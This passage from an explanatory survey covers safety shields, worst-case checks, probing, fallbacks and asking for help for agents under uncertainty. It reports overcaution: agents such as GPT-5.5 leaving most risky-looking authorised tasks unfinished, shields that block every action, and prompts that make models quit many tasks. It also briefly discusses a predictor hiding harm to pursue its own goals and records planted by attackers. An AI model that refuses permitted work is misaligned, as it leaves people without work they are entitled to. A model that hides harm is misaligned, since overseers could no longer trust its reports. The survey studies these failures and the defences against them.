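They count an unfinished authorised task as over-refusal if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step when it still had a safe action that could lead to completion. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong file name, does not count unless the record shows that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted.

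The next table shows some of their results. The agents in it rely on trained caution and do not run a worst-case check, but the same two measures would apply to agents that do.

| System | Risky-looking authorised tasks completed | Routine-looking forbidden tasks handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning editor | 57.8% | 99.5% |
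| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 on the forbidden tasks and completed twice as many of the authorised ones. Much of GPT-5.5's caution therefore did not make it safer here. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B completed 90.2% of the authorised tasks, which suggests that the ordinary version left most of its tasks unfinished out of caution rather than lack of skill.

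GuardAgent writes a program that checks each tool call. It raised GPT-5.5's safety by 0.4 percentage points but lowered its completion by about ten points. The reasoning editor is a separate model that Yang and colleagues trained to rewrite the agent's reasoning before each action, so that the agent continues with authorised work and avoids forbidden work. Across ten configurations, it raised completion by 18.2 points and safety by 5.4 points on average. With the editor, however, GPT-5.5's safety across all four task versions fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

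The completion figures are approximate because language models simulated the tools and scored the results. Human and automatic helpfulness scores differed by at most one point in 91% of comparisons, but on a four-point scale one point can separate a pass from a fail.

### Five shields on four problems

If standing still is safe, a shield that blocks every action never fails. In their experiments on four problems, Scarbro and Mangal therefore sort each run into one of three outcomes. A run fails if the agent reaches a harmful state, gets stuck if the shield blocks every action, and counts as safe if neither happens before the time limit.

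| Problem | States | Different observations | Steps per run | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 | 16 | 20 | A taxiing aircraft strays too far from the centre line or its heading |
| Obstacle | 50 | 3 | 25 | The agent enters an obstacle on a grid |
| CartPole | 82 | 82 | 15 | A cart moves too far, or the pole it balances tips too far |
| Refuel | 344 | 29 | 30 | The agent hits an obstacle or runs out of fuel away from a station |

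The sensor errors in TaxiNet come from real data on autonomous taxiing, and those in CartPole come from a network trained for the study. Scarbro and Mangal chose the error rates for the two grid problems. They also made Refuel harder, because a trained controller could solve the original version almost perfectly. In their version, the agent cannot directly observe whether it has crashed or has any fuel left.

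They compared five shields:

- The support-based shield of Carr and colleagues looks ahead for winning sets and treats all possible states alike, however improbable they are.
- The observation shield calculates probabilities from the latest observation only.
- The single-belief shield uses the whole history and one best estimate of the sensor's error rates.
- The envelope shield uses the whole history and allows for every set of error rates that fits the data.
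- The sampling shield approximates the envelope shield with 500 sampled probability estimates.

In each run, a controller trained without a shield proposed an action. If the shield blocked it, a random allowed action replaced it. Each condition had 200 runs. The error rates were either drawn at random for each run from the ranges that fit the data or chosen by a search for the rates that caused the most failures. The figures below use random error rates unless stated otherwise.

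The support-based shield did well on CartPole, where 98.5% of runs were safe and none got stuck. On Obstacle, 99% of runs got stuck with random error rates and 98% with the harmful ones, and no run was safe. On TaxiNet, the shield found no winning set, so 91% of runs got stuck and 9% failed. On Refuel, there were too many possible-world sets to compute.

These results depend mostly on how much one observation reveals. CartPole has a separate observation for each state, and one reading almost identifies the state, so the set of possible worlds stays small and its members usually have a safe action in common. In Obstacle, each observation covers about 17 states on average, and many of them need different actions.

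TaxiNet shows that the number of observations is not enough to predict the outcome. It has as many observations as states, but the network that reads the camera often mistakes one state for another, so several positions remain possible after each image. The support-based shield blocks an action if it is unsafe in any possible state, whether that state has a probability of 0.0001 or 0.49. When almost any reading could come from almost any state, each action is unsafe in at least one possible state, so the shield blocks them all.

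### Accepting actions that are probably safe

The other four shields use a relaxed rule. A belief b assigns a probability b(w) to each possible world w. The probability that action a is safe is the sum of b(w) over the worlds whose safety map allows a. If the data leave a whole set B of beliefs possible, the rule admits a when

min over b in B of Σ b(w) · [a ∈ Γ(w)] ≥ θ,

where the bracket is 1 if a is safe in w and 0 if it is not, and θ is the acceptance threshold. With θ = 1, an action passes only if it is safe in every world that has a non-zero probability under any belief in B, which is the strict check again.

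On the grid of pits and breezes, the strict check blocks the step into a side square however rare pits are. With θ = 0.95, the relaxed rule allows the step if the probability of a pit is 0.01, because the square is then about 98% likely to be safe. If the agent knows only that the probability of a pit is between 0.01 and 0.05, the square could be as little as about 91% likely to be safe, so the rule blocks the step. For the rule to allow it, the agent needs evidence that the probability of a pit is below about 0.026.

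The two-state example from the section on possible worlds shows why the minimum matters. An action that was safe only in state 1 failed at θ = 0.6, because the lowest probability of state 1 was 7/13, or about 0.54. Suppose a shield used the midpoint of each range instead. The midpoints are 0.5 for the starting probability, and 0.8 and 0.3 for the probability of the observation in states 1 and 2. The shield would calculate (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73 and allow the action.

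The observation's probability ranges in that example, 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2, were narrowed from wider ranges in the raw data. In state 1, the raw range was 0.65 to 0.95, and the only other possible observation had a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the first must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. A similar step narrows the range in state 2 from 0.1–0.5 to 0.2–0.4. With the raw ranges, the worst case would be 0.46, and the action would fail even at θ = 0.5.

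Scarbro and Mangal calculate such ranges from labelled examples with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives a valid confidence interval for any sample size. If a network never made a certain error in 100 images, the 95% interval for that error's rate still extends to 3.6%. The strict check has to treat the error as possible, while the relaxed rule can give it a small weight that shrinks as more images arrive.

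To update the set of beliefs, the envelope shield solves a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that computers handle well. Each one finds the highest or lowest possible probability of one state. The resulting set over-approximates the possible beliefs, which can only make the shield stricter.

### What the relaxed rule gains

The next table gives the results on the two problems where the support-based shield got stuck most. For each shield with a threshold, Scarbro and Mangal tried nine values of θ from 0.5 to 0.95, and the table shows the results for the value that led to the fewest failures.

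| Problem | Shield | θ | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Support-based | – | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | Observation | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet | Single-belief | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| TaxiNet | Sampling | 0.95 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| TaxiNet | Envelope | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle | Support-based | – | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacle | Observation | 0.95 | 1% | 99% | 0% |
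| Obstacle | Single-belief | 0.95 | 16% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Obstacle | Sampling | 0.95 | 8.5% | 86% | 5.5% |
| Obstacle | Envelope | 0.95 | 5.5% | 80.5% | 14% |

The support-based and observation shields had the fewest failures, but neither had any safe runs. On Obstacle, the envelope shield had about a third as many failures as the single-belief shield, but much of that difference comes from runs that got stuck. Among the runs that did not get stuck, 28% failed with the envelope shield and 34% with the single-belief shield. On TaxiNet, these figures were 32% and 42%, so the envelope shield also made the remaining runs safer there.

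When the search chose the most harmful error rates, the envelope shield failed less often than the single-belief shield but got stuck more often. On TaxiNet, the envelope shield failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 34.5%, while the single-belief shield failed in 37.5% and got stuck in 14%. On Obstacle, the envelope shield failed in 7.5% of runs and got stuck in 78.5%, compared with 12% and 56.5% for the single-belief shield.

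A small change in θ can matter more than the choice of shield. On TaxiNet, lowering the single-belief shield's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 cut its stuck rate from 15.5% to 1%, while its failure rate rose from 35.5% to 36%. The share of safe runs rose to 63%, the highest of any shield on that problem. With 200 runs, a failure rate near 36% is uncertain by about seven points either way, so the true increase in failures could be larger. The lowest failure rate measured across nine thresholds will also tend to be slightly below the true rate for that threshold.

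In a further TaxiNet test, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the confidence intervals under harmful error rates. The single-belief shield's best setting failed in 29.5% of runs and almost never got stuck. The envelope shield's best setting failed in 27% and got stuck in 19.5%. In this test, the envelope shield's stronger guarantee added very little safety.

On Refuel, the observation shield did best, although it had the least information. At θ = 0.5, 97% of its runs were safe and none got stuck. At the same threshold, the single-belief shield got stuck in 37.5% of runs. The sampling shield had at best 18.5% safe runs at any threshold. The controller may already have been good enough to benefit from a shield that rarely interfered, but the comparison did not test this because it did not include the controller without a shield.

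The envelope shield is also slow. One decision on TaxiNet took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampling shield and about 0.01 milliseconds for the single-belief shield. Scarbro and Mangal could not run the envelope shield on CartPole or Refuel. This hardly matters for CartPole, because at least 97% of runs were safe with every shield they could run.

A shield that uses conformal sets was also tested on simulated TaxiNet images. At 99.5% confidence, it got stuck in 85.5% of runs and failed in 12.5%. At 95%, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. This shield ignores the history and the probabilities of the states in its set, so it has little middle ground between getting stuck often and failing often.

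### How risk adds up

The relaxed rule no longer guarantees safety. If every action is safe with probability at least θ, a run of H steps is safe with probability at least θᴴ. With θ = 0.95 and 20 steps, this lower bound is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| θ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

This assumes that an action inside the safety map never leads to harm, as was true in all four problems. If such an action avoids harm only with probability γ, the guarantee falls to (θγ)ᴴ. The guarantee also depends on the confidence intervals containing the true error rates, which the designer can make likely but not certain.

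A guarantee of 36% means that the probability of a run not failing is at least 36%. It is calculated as if every step carried the largest permitted risk, but on many steps the allowed actions are safer than they have to be. On TaxiNet with θ = 0.95, 66% of the envelope shield's runs did not fail. With θ = 0.90, the guarantee fell to 12%, but 74.5% of runs did not fail. On Obstacle with θ = 0.95, the guarantee over 25 steps was 28% and 94% of runs did not fail, although most of these got stuck.

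The bound is most useful for choosing θ before the agent runs. To guarantee 95% safety over 20 steps, the designer needs θ = 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.9974. If this threshold blocks too many actions, the task needs better sensors or fewer risky steps.

The bound can also be useful when only a few steps carry any risk. Suppose the agent may use the relaxed rule with θ = 0.95 at most three times in a run and must pass the strict check at every other step. The probability that the whole run is safe is then at least 0.95³, or about 86%, however long the run is. For long runs with a risk at every step, the bound soon becomes too low to be useful, and only tests of complete runs can show how often the agent fails.

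Ray treats the same problem for gates with fallible judges. As with the conformal sets described earlier, the designer can divide the permitted total risk by the number of steps, H. A total of 5% over 20 steps allows 0.25% per step, and conformal calibration then requires at least 399 examples of violations to avoid blocking every action.

Calibrating on whole episodes removes the need to divide by H. The designer scores each recorded episode by its worst miss and needs at least 19 episodes for a 5% limit. The recorded episodes must resemble future ones, which is harder to ensure when the gate changes the agent's behaviour.

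### Uncertainty about how the world works

So far, the agent has known how its actions change the world and has been unsure only of its sensor's error rates. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that is also unsure how its actions change the world. It has a list of theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. One of the theories is right, but the agent doesn't know which. Averaging their probabilities could therefore underestimate the risk of harm, while using the highest one cannot.

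Relying on the most pessimistic forecast would usually block everything, because for any action, some theory will predict disaster. The paper's main bound therefore drops the least plausible theories. The agent ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest risk among the remaining theories as its estimate of the harm.

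Suppose there are four theories and the agent may take an action if the risk is at most 10%.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted risk of harm | Kept if α = 0.1 | Kept if α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | yes | yes |
| B | 25% | 2% | yes | yes |
| C | 11% | 30% | yes | yes |
| D | 4% | 90% | no | yes |

The probability-weighted average risk is 8%, so an agent that uses the average takes the action. The estimate is 30% with α = 0.1 and 90% with α = 0.03, and either estimate blocks the action.

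The designer chooses δ, the acceptable chance of error. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never falls below the true risk of any action. This holds because data generated by the true theory rarely reduce its weight by much. The probability that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. As long as this doesn't happen, the weight stays above α, so the agent keeps the theory.

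The true theory must be on the list, and the longer the list, the smaller α has to be. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The agent then drops a theory only when the data make it extremely improbable.

For independent data from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove another bound without α. The agent picks the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted risk, which is D in the example, and uses that theory's predicted risk as the bound. After enough data, this bound is never below the true risk, but the agent cannot tell from the result when it has enough.

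They tested both bounds on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a limit, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous. An arm's features could determine its average reward in 1,024 possible ways. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. Raising the permitted risk did not help much, because the risk estimates were usually far too high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. At these settings the formal guarantee no longer applied, so the experiment does not show that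 the bound can be both guaranteed and practical.

With a large α, the estimate was still above the true risk in most cases, but mainly for actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true risk of 50%, it was usually too low. The share of overestimates is therefore a poor measure of such a guardrail, because the underestimates may occur for the most dangerous actions.

Even a guardrail given the true theory let many explosions happen when it allowed a 10% risk per step. An agent that took that risk 25 times would have about a 93% chance (1 − 0.9²⁵) of setting off an explosion.

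Bengio and colleagues list excess caution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, no record of past behaviour rules out a theory that a button is harmless until its thousandth use. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. Another open problem is computation, since no agent can list all the theories that might explain what it has seen.

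Two later papers develop the idea for more general AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Bayesian predictor, called Scientist AI, that estimates the harm from another system's actions and rejects the risky ones. The predictor should also reject questions about situations to which it assigns a probability close to zero, because probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

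Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask whether such a predictor might hide harm to pursue its own goals. They argue that this is improbable if training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, though the argument depends on assumptions about how training behaves. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. The predictor could still approve a dangerous action if nothing in its data reveals the danger.

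Their guardrail compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, and blocks the action if the difference in log-odds exceeds a threshold. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising the risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and raising it from 0.01% to 0.02% increases them by 0.69, so when risks are small, the result depends more on their ratio than on their size. The test also accounts for the risk of doing nothing. If the tide has cut off the robot's retreat and it will drown if it stands still, a path with a 50% chance of survival passes the test, while a fixed limit on risk would leave the robot stuck.

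## When no action passes: looking, asking, waiting or falling back

When the strict check blocks every action, one option is to lower the acceptance threshold. The agent can instead keep the check as it is and try to shrink its set of possible worlds. If that fails, it needs something safe to do in place of the task.

The agent should usually start with a probe, an action with little or no side effect that can rule out possible worlds. Reading a file's metadata, for example, takes milliseconds and bothers nobody. But a probe is still an action, so it has to pass the check too. Opening a link in a suspicious email to see where it leads may reveal to the sender that somebody reads that address.

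Waiting makes sense when evidence will arrive without the agent doing anything, such as a delivery report or the end of someone else's job. The agent must run the check again afterwards, because the set of possible worlds can grow while it waits. Waiting also has to be safe in every possible world. On the tidal flat, it was fatal unless the robot could later see which path was dry.

Asking a person is slower and takes their time, but some facts are out of the agent's reach, and sometimes the agent needs permission. An answer about a fact rules out worlds, as a probe does. Permission changes the safety map, because it allows something that a policy forbade. If a manager approves a deletion without knowing that other people use the folder, the approval doesn't rule out any world, so the files are still at risk.

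As a last resort, the agent falls back, giving up the task at least for now. Akewar and Ranjan choose the fallback according to what is missing. The agent defers if evidence is coming, escalates to a person if it lacks authority, and abstains if no acceptable action exists.

Stopping can be an unsafe fallback. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A program that stops halfway through a transfer between two accounts may have taken money from one without adding it to the other, so it should undo the withdrawal or complete the deposit. The designer should choose fallbacks before the agent starts, and the agent should take only steps that leave it a fallback that works in every possible world, as the drones with stopping routes did. If even doing nothing could cause harm, the agent can still use minimax.

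### Deleting a folder and sending a message

Akewar and Ranjan's system, SafeCommit, sits between a language-model agent and its tools. The table lists the three worlds from the first section's example, in which an agent relies on its memory to delete a folder and send a message. The folder is assumed to be unchanged in w₃.

| World | Folder | Recipient | Delete | Send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Still temporary | Still correct | safe | safe |
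| w₂ | Now holds shared results | Still correct | unsafe | safe |
| w₃ | Still temporary | Out of date or planted by an attacker | safe | unsafe |

The agent must rule out w₂ before deleting, which it can do by checking who owns the folder and whether its path is now a link to somewhere else. It must rule out w₃ before sending, and can look up the recipient in an up-to-date directory to do so. Asking the user "Are you sure?" may not rule out either world, since the user may not know that anything has changed.

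If both checks find nothing wrong, only w₁ remains possible and the agent may do both tasks. If it cannot rule out a problem with the folder, it can move the files to a place it can restore them from. If it cannot rule out a problem with the recipient, it can ask a person to decide.

The example leaves out a fourth world, in which both memories are wrong. If the folder check finds shared results, only w₂ remains of the three worlds, so the message passes although nobody has checked the recipient. If the set included the fourth world, the message would stay blocked until the agent had looked up the recipient.

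### Choosing a probe

SafeCommit gives each probe a score. Let U(a) be the blocking worlds for action a, meaning the possible worlds in which a is unsafe, and let μ be their total weight. The score of probe p is

max over a of E[μ(U(a)) − μ(U′(a))] / (c(p) + ε),

where U′(a) is the set of blocking worlds left after the result, E is the average over possible results, c(p) is the probe's cost, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the best score is below a threshold, or the agent has used up its budget of probes, it falls back.

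Suppose w₁ has weight 0.6, w₂ has 0.3 and w₃ has 0.1. The folder check has a 70% chance of finding nothing wrong, which would rule out w₂, so on average it removes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of blocking weight. The recipient lookup removes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If both take the same effort, the agent checks the folder first. If the folder check took three times as much effort, its score would fall to 0.07 and the lookup would come first.

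Ranking probes by how much information they give would lead to a different choice. Suppose another probe shows whether the files date from today or yesterday, which are equally likely in every world. Its result carries one bit of information, while the folder check carries 0.88 bits. But deletion is just as dangerous whichever day the files date from, so the date probe removes no obstacle and its score is zero.

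The formula can still pick the wrong probe. Suppose worlds with a total weight of 0.6 block one action and worlds with a total weight of 0.05 block another. The formula ranks a probe that removes half of the 0.6 above one that removes all of the 0.05, although only the second probe would let the agent act. The simulator avoids this by using a variant that scores how much a probe reduces the smallest blocking weight across all actions.

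To keep the set small, SafeCommit merges worlds that allow exactly the same actions. This cannot change the result of the check, but the merged worlds may respond differently to a probe. For example, a folder may be unsafe to delete because it has a new owner or because its path is now a link. If one of these worlds stood for both, a probe that ruled it out would wrongly remove the other. SafeCommit therefore rebuilds the set from the full record after every probe.

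Another kind of probe reports directly which actions are safe. *Modeling action feasibility in POMDPs with boolean-valued preconditions* (Carvalho Chanel, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that patrols a cliff without knowing exactly where it is. In one square it can safely move only east, in another east or west, and in a third east, west or south. If it could be in any of the three, the strict check allows it to move only east, even if its goal lies in another direction.

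In Carvalho Chanel and colleagues' scheme, a separate system gives the robot a list of safe directions before every move. The robot then rules out every square where the list would be different. It may still not know which square it is in, but the remaining squares all allow the same moves, so the check no longer blocks any move that is safe from its true square. This works only if the separate system makes no mistakes. They also tried penalizing dangerous moves instead. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 50 for a dangerous move, the robot still made 139 dangerous moves in 500 simulations.

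### What probes gained in simulation

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator. Each episode had three actions and three to six possible worlds, one of which was true. The agent's records were stale, contradictory or planted by an attacker, or they relied on a permission that had since changed, so a false world could look like the most probable one. The researchers set α, the permitted chance of excluding the true world, to 5%. They used 2,000 episodes for calibration and 4,000 for testing, and repeated this ten times.

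| Method | Unsafe action | Task completed | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the single likeliest world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Fall back if the leading worlds score closely | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
| One random probe, then act on the likeliest world | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Worst-case check, no probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| Worst-case check, up to one targeted probe | 2.6% | 95.1% | 2.4% |
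| Worst-case check, up to two targeted probes | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

The check alone prevented most of the unsafe actions but left more than half of the tasks unfinished. With one targeted probe, the agent could finish nearly all of them, and allowing four probes instead of two brought no further gain. With a limit of two, the agent used 0.55 probes per episode on average.

A single random probe also led to 95% completion, so most of that gain came from probing itself. The check and the targeting together roughly halved the rate of unsafe actions. They helped most with contradictory records, where the rate fell from 8.2% to 1.2%. In those cases, the random probe often examined a world that didn't affect the choice of action. Planted records remained the hardest case for SafeCommit, with a 3.9% rate of unsafe actions, though acting on the most likely world was unsafe in 62.5% of those episodes.

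The 5% limit applies to all episodes, including those in which the agent does nothing. The check without probes acted in only 47.2% of episodes, so about 5.3% of the actions it allowed were unsafe. The 5.3% figure is the relevant one for a designer who cares about the reliability of each approved action.

In this simulator, lowering α to 1% reduced unsafe actions to 0.6% and raised completion to 99.4%, while adding only 0.13 probes per episode. With α at 10%, 4.8% of actions were unsafe. Stricter settings are likely to have larger drawbacks in practice, because real probes can be slow, wrong or unable to settle the question.

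The simulation used artificial worlds, probes and safety labels. Every probe gave a correct yes-or-no answer, the designers wrote the safety map by hand, and no language model was involved. Akewar and Ranjan present the simulation as a check of the mechanism, not as a prediction of how real agents would perform.

### When nobody proposes the true world

In those tests, the true world was always among the candidates. Real systems have to propose the candidates themselves, often with the help of a language model, and may miss the true one. If they miss it with probability m, the chance of an unsafe action is at most m + (1 − m)α.

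To test this, Akewar and Ranjan removed the true world from the candidates in a fraction m of episodes. Unsafe actions rose from 2.6% with nothing missing to 3.9% at m = 2%, 6.2% at m = 5%, and 10.1% at m = 10.1%, where the bound is 14.6%. About three quarters of the omissions therefore led to an unsafe action. Calibration could not help, because it only selects among the proposed worlds.

The agent never fell back in these runs, so nothing in its behaviour revealed the problem. The probes may have made it worse. Each one tested whether a particular world was the true one, so a "no" removed one false world and could leave another false world as the only candidate. A probe that returns the actual value is safer. If the agent reads the name of the folder's owner and it fits none of the candidates, the set becomes empty and the agent can tell that the true world was missing from it.

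### Deferring to a mentor

A person may recognise a danger that is not on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that hands some of its decisions to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent has a list of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get. At every step it does the following:

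1. It ranks the models by their probability given the data, and keeps them from the top down until their total probability exceeds β.
2. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these models, and calls that reward the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get.
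4. It lets the mentor act if the mentor's reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the loss of all backups. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·p),

where p is the prior probability of the true model. The number c comes from a "twin" of the true model, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. It is the twin's prior probability divided by p.

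As long as E has not happened, no data can distinguish the twin from the true model, so the twin stays c times as probable as the true model. The true model rarely loses much of its probability, for the reason given earlier for Bengio and colleagues' bound. So if β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps the twin among its models and assigns a pessimistic value of zero to any action that causes E. The agent takes a better action if there is one and otherwise defers to the mentor. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even think of it beforehand.

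The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. If p is 1% and c is 1/1,000, a 95% guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. If the agent first learns from the mentor's actions until p reaches 50%, the same guarantee requires β = 0.999975.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero. The agent can do better than the mentor, as in one example where the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and the agent learns to prefer the one with the higher reward.

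These results assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true world and that its list of mentor models includes the mentor's policy. A computer must also be able to recognise E within the same time and memory limits that apply to the world-models. The theorem does not rule out the mentor causing E, and it does not cover events that have already happened once. No computer could run the agent with a realistic list of models. In an online post with the same title, Cohen adds that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human, and that the safety results might not hold for practical approximations.

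### How many questions it takes

Cohen and Hutter do not say how quickly the agent's questions become rare. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks falls to zero, disaster becomes almost certain in some situations, even if the mentor would always avoid it.

Suppose an agent faces a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation. It asks what to do in 1,000 of them and has to guess between two actions in the rest, so it gets about 450,000 decisions wrong. If each wrong decision has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing disaster, the agent's chance of avoiding disaster throughout is about 1 in 77,000.

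The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern it can learn and if an action that is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm learns from the mentor's answers and usually follows the policy that fits them, but it asks again when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action. Under these assumptions, both the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which the agent asks fall to zero over time.

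*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward and can never start again. If n numbers describe each situation, the paper's bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, this allows an agent making a million decisions to ask for help with 3% of them if n = 1, 10% if n = 2, and 53% if n = 10. With n = 10, halving that share would take about four million times as many decisions.

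Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "barely sublinear" for large n and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Records of earlier decisions could reduce the number of questions the agent needs to ask. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and measures similarity perfectly, so it does not cover agents that cannot tell which possible world they are in.

### When people tire of questions

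Half a million questions would tire anyone, and tired people approve requests without reading them. Someone who carefully reviews ten requests a day may protect the system better than someone who approves a hundred by habit. An approval given by habit doesn't rule out any possible world, but the agent may act as if it did. Asking often can therefore reduce safety as well as waste time.

One remedy is to count the person's time against a question, so that it has to remove more blocking weight than a file lookup to be worth asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives the agent a fixed budget of optional questions to use where the answer would change what it does. Confirmations that the policy requires, such as approval before a consequential action, do not count towards the budget. If the budget has run out and a question is still needed to rule out a blocking world, the agent should fall back,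 because treating silence as a "yes" would defeat the check.

The trigger for asking also matters. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex and GitHub Copilot's agent mode can run operations without approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment, and ask only when an operation would reach outside the sandbox. Cursor asks when the estimated risk is high, and Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent ask when its confidence is low. The sandbox rule is closest to the worst-case check, because a sandbox contains an action's effects whichever world is true. Low confidence is the weakest trigger, since planted records can make an agent confident when it is wrong.

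Some information is available only from the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, separately from its confidence in its next action. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they did not state. The agent could not find such a preference by looking through files, so it is better to ask the user about that than about facts the agent can find for itself.

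An agent can also do useful work before it asks or while it waits. In a case study from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents must choose the cheapest supplier that meets a delivery deadline they haven't been told. They can search documents for the deadline, ask a person, or extract the suppliers' current prices, which they will need whatever the deadline is.

### Language-model agents that quit

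A much simpler fallback is to tell an agent that it may quit. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks, such as transferring money or controlling a smart lock. The instructions were harmless but left out something important, and the simulator created conditions likely to expose mistakes.

Each model worked under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed it. The third told the agent to quit whenever it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, which is close to the worst-case check put into words. Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the first and third prompts for five of the models.

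| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit under third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, the third prompt raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just allowing the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents strongly tend to carry on unless they are clearly told when to stop.

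The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because the open-weight models hardly ever quit. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because it had not been very helpful on them before, and Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. But all the tasks contained a trap, so the test does not show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon harmless work. The Llama model also shows that a prompt gives no guarantee.

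### Recovering instead of refusing

Quitting does not help an agent that is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action with a better one. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a small, one-billion-parameter language model to estimate how close the agent will come to failure if it takes a proposed action and then does its best to recover. If the model predicts failure, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

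In a driving test, the models received a written description of the car's position and the obstacles, and chose whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5% and failed in 59.4%. A guardrail that had access to the simulator's exact state succeeded in 85.2%.

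Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect other language models as they drove, and compared it with a guardrail that could only refuse. The refusing guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused, whereas a real car would have kept moving. This guardrail did not raise the share of runs that reached the goal.

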